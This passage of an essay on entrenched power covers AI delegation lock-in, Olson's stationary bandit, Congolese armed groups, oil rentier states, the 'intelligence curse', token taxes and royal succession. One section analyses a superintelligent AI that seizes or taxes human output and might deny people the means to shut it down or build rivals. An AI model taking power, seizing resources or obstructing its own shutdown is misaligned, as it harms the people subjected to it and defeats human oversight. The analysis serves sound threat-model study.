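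Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, describe this as a problem of delegation. An agency hands a task to an AI system, reduces its staff and loses expertise. If the system later performs badly, the agency may be unable to take the task back. They call this "failure by success" because the early efficiency gains lead to the dependence. They also mention sunk costs, but money already spent is a poor reason to continue. As Pierson points out, people stay on a path because leaving it would require new investment. For an agency, this would include years of training.

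Wuttke and colleagues tested how people in Britain react when government delegates tasks to AI. Respondents read descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits or bail decisions, handled either by people or with the help of AI. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. When the descriptions emphasised that the decisions were hard to understand, reverse or challenge, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. The experiment measures attitudes, so it can't show whether any agency is unable to reverse its delegation to AI. It does suggest that voters would object if they learned of an agency's dependence while it was still reversible.

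### When others stop checking

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models how people decide whether to check AI output. Users have five strategies, ranging from working through the reasoning themselves to accepting whatever the system produces. They switch strategies depending on how much they trust the system, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. Some care mainly about speed, others about reliability or understanding. Hila has no data on how often people switch, so the model shows what could happen but not how likely it is.

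Hila describes three possible outcomes for society. In *delegation lock-in*, careful users stop checking because they can't keep up with everyone else. This may not last, since undetected errors could spread until nobody can tell good work from bad. In *stratified assurance*, a minority keeps checking. In *high-integrity provenance*, institutions require people to disclose their use of AI and document their sources, and enforce this with audits and penalties.

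To explain the lock-in, Hila adapts Arthur's model. The value of delegating to AI when *n* people do so is

*P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*,

where *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take, and *r* is the benefit from each person who works the same way. Hila assumes that quality eventually falls as more people delegate, because errors spread and people get worse at spotting them. Suppose it falls from 8 to 4 as *n* goes from 0 to 100, with *C* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.1. The value of delegating still rises, from 16 to 18. People would find delegation more attractive than ever while the quality of their work had halved.

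Hila also describes the choice between checking and delegating as a prisoner's dilemma, which does not fit the idea of lock-in well. Suppose two people each get 3 if both check and 2 if both delegate. If only one checks, the one who delegates gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each person then does better by delegating, whatever the other does. Careful users would delegate even if most people still checked, and if the game is played only once, there is no better stable state for them to lose. Hila's account of small groups that agree on disclosure fits better. In those groups, each person does best by doing what the others do, so a group can settle on either high or low standards.

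Checking AI output is more like a coordination game than a prisoner's dilemma if it gets harder as other people stop doing it. Farmers can't rely on predatory insects to eat pests if pesticide drifts over from their neighbours' fields, so whole districts tend to use either insects or pesticide. Checking could work the same way. A reviewer can easily trace a claim to its source if someone has already checked that source. If the source is also unchecked AI output, the reviewer has to go further back, and at some point it is no longer worth the trouble. In that case, a single agreement to start checking again might be enough, because checking is easy once most people do it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement would need continued enforcement, because people would start to cheat as soon as enforcement stopped.

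### When AI makes switching cheaper

AI could also weaken lock-in because it can do much of the work of switching, such as rewriting old software, converting records to a new format and teaching staff a new system. Easy translation between systems would weaken the feedback itself. If users of A and B could exchange everything easily, each new user would add 1 to the value of both options. A's lead would no longer matter, so people could again choose the option they preferred.

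The keyboard example suggests a limit to this. Anyone can now change a computer's keyboard layout in the settings for free, but hardly anyone does. The remaining obstacle is having to relearn how to type, and the gain is too small to make that worthwhile.

Reliance on AI may also be hard to reverse. Being able to rewrite software cheaply makes it easier to switch AI systems, which limits the power of any single supplier, but it does little to replace experienced staff who have left. An agency could change its AI supplier every year and still be unable to do the work without AI. AI tutors might speed up retraining, though people would still need practice on real cases. An agency could preserve some of its staff's skills by having them work without AI for a few weeks each year, which would also show whether they still can.

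## Rulers with a stake in what their subjects produce

Even a ruler nobody can remove may have a reason to treat people well if he lives off what they produce. The economist Mancur Olson came to this idea by reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. These warlords taxed people heavily and pocketed much of the money. But Feng also used his army to suppress bandits, including a large band led by White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits.

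Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, explains this preference by how long each kind of thief stays. A *roving bandit* robs a village and moves on. Anything he leaves behind will probably go to the next gang, so he takes everything, and the villagers soon produce little worth stealing. A *stationary bandit* holds a territory and keeps other thieves out. He takes only part of each harvest, as a tax, because people who can keep the rest will go on planting. He also gains from protecting them and building roads, as long as this brings in more tax than it costs. Olson calls this stake in a society's total output an *encompassing interest*. He thinks most governments of large societies began with bandits who settled down, not with an agreement among the governed.

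### How much a ruler takes

Suppose people would produce 100 if nobody taxed them, and each percentage point of tax makes them produce 1 less. At a tax rate *t* they produce 100(1 − *t*), and the autocrat who rules them collects 100*t*(1 − *t*). The slope of this revenue curve is 100(1 − 2*t*), so revenue rises until the tax rate reaches one half and falls after that. An autocrat who wants as much revenue as possible therefore takes half of what people produce. They produce 50, and the autocrat gets 25.

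McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, compare such an autocrat with a ruling majority that also earns income in the market. Let *F* be the majority's share of market income. In the example, the majority receives all the tax revenue plus a share *F* of what remains after tax:

100[*t*(1 − *t*) + *F*(1 − *t*)²].

This is highest when 1 − 2*t* − 2*F*(1 − *t*) = 0, which gives

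*t* = (1 − 2*F*)/(2 − 2*F*).

| Who rules | Tax rate | Output | Rulers' income | Everyone else's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An autocrat | 1/2 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| A majority earning a quarter of market income | 1/3 | 67 | 33 | 33 |
| A majority earning half of market income | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The majority taxes less because it loses wages and profits as well as tax revenue when output falls. When *F* is 1/2 or more, it loses more from any redistribution than it gains. McGuire and Olson call such a majority "super-encompassing", and prove that it redistributes nothing to itself and provides the ideal amount of public goods.

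Real democracies often fall short of this because small groups get their way on the issues they care about. Olson notes that a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity. If its members bear 1% of the national loss, they gain from a favour worth $1 to them as long as it costs the country less than $100.

### Why an autocrat spends too little on public goods

Let *G* be public spending on things like roads and order, and let people's potential output be 2*a*√*G*, where *a* stands for how productive they are. At a tax rate of one half, they produce half of this, or *a*√*G*, and the ruler collects half of that. After paying for the public goods, the ruler keeps

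(*a*/2)√*G* − *G*,

which is highest when *a*/(4√*G*) = 1, or *G* = (*a*/4)².

If *a* is 40, the autocrat spends 100 and people produce 400. The last unit of spending raises output by 2, but the autocrat gets only half of that and so just breaks even on it. Spending 400 would be better for the country, even at the same tax rate, because an additional 300 in spending would raise output by 400, to 800. But the autocrat would pay the whole 300 and get back only 200.

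### When a ruler expects to fall

An autocrat who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year. Olson adds that such a ruler gains by defaulting on debts and printing money.

Suppose a ruler who seizes everything gets 100 this year but only 5 in each later year, because people stop investing, while a ruler who taxes gets 25 every year. Let *δ* be what one unit of income next year is worth to the ruler today, allowing for impatience and the risk of losing power. Taxing is then worth 25/(1 − *δ*) and seizing is worth 100 + 5*δ*/(1 − *δ*), so taxing is better only if *δ* is at least 75/95, or about 0.79. Even a perfectly patient ruler would seize everything if the yearly risk of losing power were above about 21%.

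Autocrats can promise not to do this, but no court can hold them to it. People invest less if they merely suspect that the ruler or an unknown successor may become desperate. Olson therefore thinks subjects have good reason to mean it when they say "long live the king".

### Armed groups in eastern Congo

In eastern Congo, dozens of armed groups and parts of the national army have lived off villages and mines since the 1990s. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra 2018; final version 2020) tests when such groups settle in one place. Surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages and used residents' memories to reconstruct who had controlled the village and its mines each year from 1995 to 2013.

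The study uses two price booms that began far from Congo. In 2000, demand for the PlayStation 2 helped drive the price of coltan, an ore used in electronics, from $90 to $590 per kilogram before it collapsed. Gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors looked for a safe place for their money. Coltan leaves the mine in heavy sacks that are easy to see and tax at a roadblock, whereas a miner can hide or even swallow a day's gold. Sánchez de la Sierra compares places with and without each mineral as the mineral's US price changed, controlling for lasting differences between places and for events that affected the whole region.

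The estimates imply that doubling the coltan price made an armed group about 5 percentage points more likely to control a coltan mine, and about 4 points more likely to tax the output and to provide security there. Doubling the gold price had no clear effect on who controlled the gold mines, but it made armed groups 8 points more likely to control the villages where miners spent their money, and 10 points more likely to provide security there, which suggests that the groups settled wherever they could collect taxes.

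These effects are modest, and they came with more violence. In 2000 the share of coltan municipalities that were attacked rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 in gold municipalities, as groups fought over who would tax them.

The coltan boom also led armed groups to close tax offices and courts in nearby villages. A doubling of the price made the same group about 5.5 percentage points less likely to maintain each of these. Easier income evidently led these rulers to put less effort into governing, even though villagers still did the mining.

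Not every stationary bandit made people better off. Sánchez de la Sierra measures welfare by cattle purchases, weddings and the number of people moving in. Welfare was higher under local militias and the Congolese army than where nobody ruled. It was no higher under groups from outside the area, although they also taxed and guarded mines. Households regarded village militias as legitimate in 75% of cases and outside groups in 17%. A stake in output may therefore be enough to make a ruler protect a mine, but not to make the people around it better off.

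### What happened when taxing became impossible

The price booms don't test Olson's claim about time horizons, because a higher price makes staying more valuable but also attracts rivals who may shorten the stay. *On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) tests the claim using a military operation. The FDLR, a brutal armed group descended from forces that carried out the Rwandan genocide, ruled a chiefdom called Basile. In the 18 villages surveyed in and next to Basile, it collected about $500 per village a year in poll taxes, ran courts almost everywhere and rarely pillaged. In 2009, about 30,000 Congolese and UN soldiers drove it into a nearby forest, where it could no longer tax the villages but could still raid them.

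The share of these villages that the FDLR pillaged in a year rose from 5% to 34%, with no such rise elsewhere. Attacks meant as punishment barely increased, and other armed groups did not attack more. A former fighter told the researchers that "the bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it." *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, finds that the raids lasted four to five years and brought many more kidnappings and rapes.

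This is better evidence for Olson than the price booms, since the FDLR had few ties to the villagers and is unlikely to have spared them out of kindness. But the operation took away the group's income as well as its prospect of staying in the villages. Hungry fighters in the forest might have raided their former subjects even if they had expected to return. The comparison also rests on one armed group in one small area.

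### Secure rulers who ruined their countries

Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Congo from 1965 to 1997. He had decades to profit from a richer country, but its roads fell apart and income per person dropped by more than half. Robinson (2001), in *When is a State Predatory?*, suggests that rulers may neglect roads and other public investments because these also help their opponents to organise. A ruler with a larger stake in the country has more to lose from being overthrown, and a patient ruler cares more about that loss.

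In the earlier example, with *a* at 40, suppose that staying in power is worth 1,000 to the ruler and each unit of √*G* adds one percentage point to the risk of losing it. The ruler now maximises 20√*G* − *G* − 10√*G* and spends 25 instead of 100. If a more patient ruler values staying in power at 1,600, spending falls to 4. In Robinson's own model the effect can go either way. Valuable natural resources make neglect more likely, because they make power more valuable without making roads more useful. An educated population makes neglect less likely, because public investment then brings in more.

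Olson could answer that Mobutu never felt safe and so behaved like a roving bandit for 32 years, but that argument is circular if the plunder is the only evidence of his short time horizon. The Congolese military operation avoids this problem because it was an outside event that changed time horizons.

A secure ruler can also be wrong about what makes a country productive. Mao Zedong had good reason to want large harvests in 1958, but his Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people, partly because officials reported grain that did not exist. AI might give a ruler better information, but the ruler could still ignore it.

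### When machines supply the output

Suppose AI takes over work, making what people can produce worth less. The table continues the public-spending example and is only an illustration.

| People's productivity *a* | Public spending | People's output | What people keep | Ruler's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| 20 | 25 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 10 | 6.25 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 |

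When people's productivity halves, public spending on them brings in less tax, so the ruler cuts it from 100 to 25. Their income falls to a quarter of its earlier level, whereas it would only have halved if spending had stayed at 100.

The ruler's income from machines does not affect this calculation. A ruler who earned a million from robots would still spend 100 on people with a productivity of 40, because the spending would still pay for itself. The motive to spend weakens only as people's own work loses value. If AI instead made people twice as productive, the ruler would spend four times as much on them. States that depend on oil offer some evidence of what happens when most revenue comes from sources other than people's work.

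A ruler with machines would still want public goods such as power lines and ports, but data centres need few local workers. Such a ruler would have an encompassing interest in the territory but not in its population.

The example leaves out the possibility that a ruler shares income out of kindness, which might become easier to afford. If machines brought in 10,000, giving people the 200 they used to keep would cost the ruler 2% of that income. People would then depend on the ruler's character or on their own ability to cause trouble.

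If most voters in a democracy lost their wages, *F* would fall to zero, and a ruling majority would tax the owners of the machines at the autocrat's rate of one half. Voters would then have an income without work, provided they really controlled the government, but the owners would have a strong reason to prevent them from controlling it.

### A superintelligence that collects taxes

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies Olson's theory to an AI far more capable than any human. The AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it gives no weight to human welfare. To make paperclips it needs zinc, which people own. Thompson asks when the AI would do something other than take all the zinc, under assumptions that put people in a progressively worse position.

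At first people can punish theft, for example by cutting off the AI's electricity. If punishing costs them less than letting the theft pass, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc instead. Next, the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move some of their production to a rival that steals less, so a patient AI takes only a part. Then even this escape closes and a single AI rules. It now faces the choice between taxing and seizing described earlier. If *S* is what seizing brings in at first, *s* what it brings in each period afterwards and *T* the regular tax, the AI taxes as long as

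*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Thompson expects an AI to meet this condition easily, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. Even an AI that enslaved people would then have a reason to keep them healthy.

In the last case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on. There is then no zinc for the AI to steal, so it either pays in advance or leaves them alone. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if sanctions, exit and patience all fail at once.

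Every case except the sanctions one depends on the assumption that human output stays worth taking. Rival AIs have no reason to attract people whose work they don't want, and refusing to make zinc doesn't threaten an AI that can make its own. Thompson defends the assumption with *comparative advantage*, the principle that it can be worthwhile to leave a task to someone who is worse at it. An AI might refine zinc better than people do but have more valuable uses for its time, such as designing spacecraft.

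This argument works if the AI has a fixed amount of computing power, but it is much weaker if the AI can build more machines. Suppose a machine uses 1 unit of energy a day and refines 10 kilograms of zinc, while a person needs 5 units, including food, and refines 2 kilograms. An AI short of machines may leave the zinc to people. Once it can build enough of them, the energy that supports one person could run five machines, which refine 50 kilograms. Comparative advantage shows how to divide tasks among the workers who exist, not whether people's work will be worth the land and energy they live on. Olson compares a stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, but that rancher would get rid of the cattle if he could earn more from wheat.

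In that case, the AI's patience no longer protects people. In the earlier example, seizing everything brought in only 5 a year afterward because people stopped producing. If the AI could instead earn 30 a year by running its own machines on what it had seized, it would gain more from seizing than from a tax of 25 however patient it was, and the gain would be larger the more it cared about the future.

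Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to steal, but it might still harm people, for instance by polluting, and Thompson suggests they could pay it to stop. It is unclear what they would pay with. An AI that doesn't need human work may still want the land under people's houses, as Guatemala's planters wanted village land as well as workers. Thompson also cites an argument by the economist Joshua Gans that does not depend on human output. Gans argues that an AI might hold back from seizing everything because it would have to delegate the job to other AIs that it couldn't control.

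Robinson's objection applies here too. A patient AI would have a lot to lose if people built a rival or found a way to shut it down. It might tax them moderately and still deny them computers and advanced education, much as a dictator might choose not to build roads.

Thompson's warning about short-sighted AI is more convincing. Some safety researchers want to build systems that care only about the near future, because they should have less reason to seek power. Thompson points out that if such a system gained power anyway, it would behave like a roving bandit. The same could be true of a patient system that expected its developer to replace it within months. The operation against the FDLR suggests that a partly successful attempt to remove a powerful AI could create a similar danger, since the soldiers ended the group's taxes years before they could stop its raids.

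## Rulers who live on revenue their people do not produce

Olson's stationary bandit protects villagers because they grow the harvest he taxes. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy described how Iran's government needed its people much less, because it lived largely on oil and its income hardly depended on how productive most Iranians were. Economists call such income *rent*, meaning what a resource earns beyond the cost of producing it, hence the term *rentier state*. The idea caught on after Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani edited a book about it in 1987.

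If AI did most of the work, many more governments could live on revenue their people do not produce. Oil states already do, and while some neglect their people, others give them free schools and hospitals.

### Whether oil keeps dictators in power

Oil revenue could free a ruler from depending on the public. A government that doesn't need taxes has less reason to bargain with its citizens, and citizens who pay little tax have less reason to ask where the money goes. The ruler can also use oil money to buy support with government jobs and contracts, and to pay soldiers and police to control everyone else. The effect on taxes is measurable but limited. *The “Resource Curse”* (Clase, 2026) reports that each additional 1% of GDP from natural resources goes with a drop of 0.2 percentage points in the share of GDP collected in tax. At that rate, a country that gets 30% of its GDP from oil would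 collect about 6 percentage points less of its GDP in tax than it otherwise would.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Oil exporters were markedly less democratic, in the Middle East and elsewhere. So were exporters of other minerals, but not of other commodities. Ross found at least limited support for two explanations: that oil revenue lets governments keep taxes low and fund patronage, and that it lets them spend more on repression.

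But Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in more than oil, so Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800. Countries were not less democratic when they relied more on resources, and in many versions of the analysis they were slightly more democratic. Among the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined, democracy tended to be weaker when resource income was higher in eight and stronger in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

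Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that a country's own past is the wrong comparison. Suppose an oil state became slightly more democratic in the 1980s while many dictatorships without oil became democracies. Oil would look harmless in that country's own history, even if it had kept the country from becoming a democracy too. Something like this happened. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies at more than twice the rate of countries with it, and at five times the rate if only larger producers count as oil countries.

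Andersen and Ross think this is because governments began to receive the money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the rent from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they can't prove this explanation. Their estimates also depend on when they assume the change took place. An additional $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score on a 100-point democracy scale over five years by 1 point if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. They consider both figures too low because the estimates average over all countries, whereas other studies find that oil keeps dictatorships in place but has no average effect on democracies.

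Smith and Waldner (2021) are more sceptical in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* because results differ so much between regions. They attribute what looks like a worldwide pattern to particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa.

Brausmann and Grieg (2023) used the timing of giant oil and gas discoveries, which is partly luck, to estimate how these discoveries affect an autocrat's hold on power. A large find cut the autocrat's risk of losing power by 30% to 50% and more than doubled their remaining time in office. In the paper's model, both the ruler and the opposition buy weapons, and a discovery makes the opposition wait longer before it attacks. The results are fairly good evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power, but weaker evidence that it prevents democracy, because many autocrats who fall are replaced by other autocrats.

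None of this shows that oil turns established democracies into dictatorships, and most of the countries that lead in AI are democracies. However, the democracies in these studies still needed their people to work.

### What separates a curse from a better outcome

*Institutional dynamics produce resource curse traps* (Molla, Levin and Weber, 2026) presents a mathematical model of communities that depend on industries such as mining. These industries draw workers and investment away from others. They also weaken the public institutions that should turn the income into schools and roads, so more of the money is lost. Without schools and roads, other industries can't develop, the communities depend even more on extraction, and their institutions weaken further.

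In the model, a region settles into one of two stable outcomes. Either it has weak institutions and does little besides extraction, or it has strong institutions and a varied economy. The outcome depends on the region's human capital (people's skills) and social capital (the ties that help them cooperate) when extraction begins. According to Clase, the leak in public institutions creates the trap. A fall in commodity prices can push even a diversified region into the bad outcome, and the region may stay there after conditions improve. A large investment in skills and infrastructure can get it out.

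The model shows what these links would do together, but it can't show how strong they are in a particular country. *Institutions and the resource curse* (Hodler, Lechner and Raschky, 2023) studied 3,800 districts in sub-Saharan Africa and found mixed support for the importance of institutions. Mines did more for development, and led to less conflict, where institutions were strong. But rises in world mineral prices affected mining districts in much the same way whether institutions were strong or weak.

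Rich democracies would enter an AI economy with plenty of human capital, but it may protect them less against dependence on AI than against dependence on oil. In the model, skills protect a region because they support other industries. An oil field may draw engineers away from a software company, but AI can write the software in their place.

### Why Oman built schools

Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received just over $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

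*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) explains the difference by what the rulers feared. Oman's Sultan Said was no more generous than the rulers of Equatorial Guinea. In 1968 he allocated 75% of the budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He told British diplomats that they had lost India because they educated the people. But a rebellion in the south had grown into a Marxist movement seeking to take over the whole country, and a second group was organising elsewhere. In July 1970 Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British support, and within days he ordered new schools and clinics. Oman had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. Qaboos also spent more on the army, since there was enough oil money for both.

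Eibl and Hertog then tested this explanation on countries around the world. Where an organised mass movement threatened to take over the central government of an oil-rich country, secondary school enrolment in the next 15 years was 15 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Enrolment did not rise in this way where the movement only wanted to break away, or where the country had little oil. The estimate relies on nine threatened oil states, and the pattern seems to hold only for left-wing movements, which are the most likely to demand a share of the wealth.

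Rulers seldom withdraw such benefits, partly because cuts would give their opponents a cause. Qaboos had also justified the coup by his father's refusal to spend oil money on the people, so his claim to rule depended on spending it on them. Gulf governments have nevertheless been trying to save money. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) asked Qataris to choose among various subsidies and kinds of state spending, and found a clear order of preference. A ruler could therefore begin by cutting the benefits that citizens would miss least.

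Most people who work in the richest Gulf states don't receive these benefits. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners. They do most of the work outside government, can rarely become citizens and usually need an employer's sponsorship to stay. Gulf rulers thus do much less for the migrants they depend on than for citizens whose work they could largely do without. Migrants have little leverage because the government can deport them and employers can recruit others, while citizens are harder to remove. The citizens' position is encouraging for people whose work AI makes unnecessary, but only as long as their rulers have to take them into account for some other reason.

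### Norway's fund and Alaska's dividend

Norway had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years when it discovered a large oil field in 1969. Its officials were competent and mostly honest, and its newspapers watched them closely. *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens 2013) uses a model to explain why it matters that these institutions came before the oil. Leaders who could do as they liked before resource money arrived have little reason to accept limits afterward, but Norway's leaders already faced such limits.

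Norway puts its oil income into a fund now worth more than $300,000 per resident, and the government normally spends only about what the fund is expected to earn. People benefit mainly through public services and pensions, so those who arrive late in life get less. A full minimum pension, for instance, requires 40 years of residence. But oil provides only about 30% of government revenue, and much of the rest comes from taxes on what people earn and buy, so Norway is not a good example of a state that can do without its workers.

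Alaska is a closer match because it has no state income tax. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties and similar mineral income into a permanent fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Kaznacheev (2026), in *From Oil Wells to Citizens’ Wealth*, argues that the payments make residents watch how the state manages its oil wealth. Politicians call the dividend the "third rail" of Alaskan politics because tampering with it can end a career. Children and foreign permanent residents also receive it, but newcomers must first live in Alaska for a full calendar year.

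Voters' attachment to the dividend has kept it in place but hasn't protected its size. Since 2018 the state has drawn about 5% of the fund's value each year, and legislators decide how much of that goes to residents and how much to the government. The fund holds over $80 billion, so the draw is roughly $4 billion, or more than $5,000 for each of about 740,000 residents. In 2025 the dividend was around $1,000, the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation. Kaznacheev regards the 2018 rule as a departure from the fund's founding principles because it brought back the political discretion the fund was supposed to exclude.

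Even a $5,000 dividend would not be enough to live on. Alaskans can accept a shrinking dividend because most of them have other income, which people replaced by AI might not have. Alaska is also part of a larger democracy whose federal government still taxes wages.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that advanced AI will be more like oil than like earlier machines. It takes a lot of capital to develop, a few companies and states are likely to control it, and they can earn money from it without needing many people. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine expect powerful organisations to care less about people who no longer bring in taxes or profits, leaving those people with only their votes and the threat of rebellion as leverage. For example, even if parents still preferred human teachers, a government would gain no revenue from schooling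 children who would never earn taxable wages.

Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun if corporate taxes rose towards 75% of government revenue, the share that Saudi Arabia gets from oil. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country. But the source of a government's revenue is, on its own, a poor guide to how it treats people. Saudi Arabia depends on oil far more than Norway does, and it still pays for its citizens' schools and hospitals.

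It also matters who receives the income. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to protect dictators only when governments took the profits from foreign companies. AI profits now go mostly to private companies. While that lasts, governments still depend on taxing wages, and the more immediate danger is that rich companies will buy political influence. Competition could also shrink the profits. If many suppliers offered similar AI systems, prices would fall towards cost and customers would get most of the benefit. That would leave less rent for anyone to live on, though it wouldn't bring back people's jobs.

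Oman is a difficult case for Drago and Laine's argument, because an oil-rich autocrat there provided for people whose work he hardly needed. They reply that the ruler's underlying incentives had not changed, and that a ruler who gives in to a threat can later return to repression. The first point is true, but Omanis still got schools. The return to repression has not happened in Oman, where child deaths kept falling for decades after the rebels' defeat in the 1970s. Their last and most serious reply is that with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones, rulers would have no rebellion to fear.

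Oil has never freed a ruler from needing soldiers and officials. Qaboos needed soldiers to fight the rebels and officials to run the new schools. Soldiers can change sides, which Eibl and Hertog count among the risks of repression, and officials can refuse orders or work badly. Obedient AI systems would remove these risks, and with them the main reason Gulf rulers were generous. Norway's courts and elections would limit its leaders for longer, since they work even when leaders don't fear a rebellion. But they still rely on soldiers and officials who would refuse to help a leader ignore them.

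Oil states also need foreign buyers, because a ruler can't do much with oil except sell it. Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz during the 2026 war showed how exposed this makes them. Many of the final customers are households that pay for fuel out of their wages. Drago and Laine expect that in an economy with few wages, companies and governments would trade mostly with one another, in things like energy, land and computing power. A ruler with capable AI and robots might not even need to sell much, since the machines could build the palaces and weapons that oil money now buys. Such a ruler could still depend on other countries for chips, and those countries could set conditions. They might not use that leverage on behalf of the ruler's subjects, since oil importers seldom have.

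Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to prepare their people for other work, but Drago and Laine point out that AI does not run out. A government could still lose its AI income if a foreign company developed a better system, but it would have no reason to train people in response if machines were also better at the other work.

### A state that lives on taxing AI

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, to replace some of the revenue that governments would lose as wages fell. Companies usually charge by the token, so a 10% tax, for example, would raise 10 cents for each $1 of tokens used. The tax would apply only to final customers' use, so that it did not discourage companies from using AI to make other things. The money would go to the customer's country, which would give countries without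 AI companies a share.

Cloud companies, whose computers run many of the models, would check how many tokens a provider had sold. If the count was unreliable, tax officials would assume an average for that type of model, much as Norway uses standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors could inspect the model. A company that ran a freely available model on its own computers could avoid most of these checks. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do when European countries taxed digital services.

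The proposal's supporters want governments to act before they lose the incentive to look after citizens, but passing a tax early doesn't preserve that incentive. A later government could keep collecting the tax and spend it on something else. It would then live on AI revenue much as the Saudi government lives on oil revenue. The tax could even help create the kind of state that Mahdavy described, because it would move AI income from companies to the state.

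Taxing only final customers would help slightly, since they need money to buy anything. But if the government gave a household $1 and the household spent all of it on taxed AI services, only about 9 cents would come back as tax. Olson's autocrat, who takes half of what people produce, has a much larger stake in their prosperity.

Governments could instead pay the money directly to residents, as Alaska does. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that direct payments are the most effective way to share oil wealth and prevent conflict, but that sharing only a small part of it can trigger conflict. A token AI dividend might therefore be worse than none in an unstable country. Residents would also need a way to keep the payments from shrinking. Alaska's constitution protects the money in the fund but leaves the size of the dividend to the legislature.

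## Death, succession and inheritance as limits on entrenched power

Sultan Qaboos ruled Oman for almost fifty years without publicly naming an heir. He left a sealed letter for his relatives to open if they couldn't agree on a successor. When he died in January 2020, they opened it straight away and accepted the cousin he had chosen.

Death ends even the most secure ruler's hold on power, and the handover that follows is often dangerous for the regime. An heir may be less able than the old ruler or want different things, and has to win over generals and ministers who were loyal to someone else. Large fortunes also change hands at death and are often split among several children. Death is a much weaker limit on a party or a family, which can carry on without any particular member, and it may not limit an AI system at all.

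### Why rulers avoid naming an heir

A ruler who names an heir creates a rival, because the heir gains if the ruler dies early, and officials who expect to serve the heir have reason to start doing him or her favours. The political scientist John Herz called this the *crown-prince problem* in 1952. But if a ruler names nobody, courtiers expect a fight over the throne, and an ageing ruler can't promise them that anyone will reward their loyalty afterwards, so some may stage a coup before the fight begins.

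The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that inheritance by the eldest son, or *primogeniture*, largely solves both problems, because everyone knows who comes next and a son is young enough to wait. Suppose a king has 15 years left to live, and his heir is *d* years younger and will die at the same age. If the heir waits, he will rule for *d* years. If he attempts a coup, he is equally likely to rule for 15 + *d* years or be executed, so on average he would rule for (15 + *d*)/2 years. A son 22 years younger than the king therefore does better by waiting (22 years rather than 18.5), while a brother 10 years younger does better by rebelling (12.5 years rather than 10).

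Even a young heir may attempt a coup if it is likely enough to succeed. Qaboos was 30 years younger than the father he overthrew in 1970. With that age gap and the same 15-year wait, a coup is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above two thirds, but Qaboos had British support, which improved his odds.

### Kings with sons and kings with brothers

In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Some states practised primogeniture. In others, the king's brothers inherited before his sons, or the nobles elected a king, usually from the royal family.

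| | Eldest son | Election | Brothers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Lost the throne to domestic rivals | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign in years | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age gap to successor in years | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |

Perhaps only kings who were already secure could introduce primogeniture, so Kokkonen and Sundell also compared each state before and after it changed its rule of succession. At any given time, a monarch's risk of losing the throne was still about two thirds lower under primogeniture than under election, but only 12 states changed their rule. The researchers also counted a new law only once it had produced a successor who kept the throne for at least a year. Failed attempts to introduce primogeniture therefore count under the older rule, which probably makes primogeniture look somewhat safer than it was.

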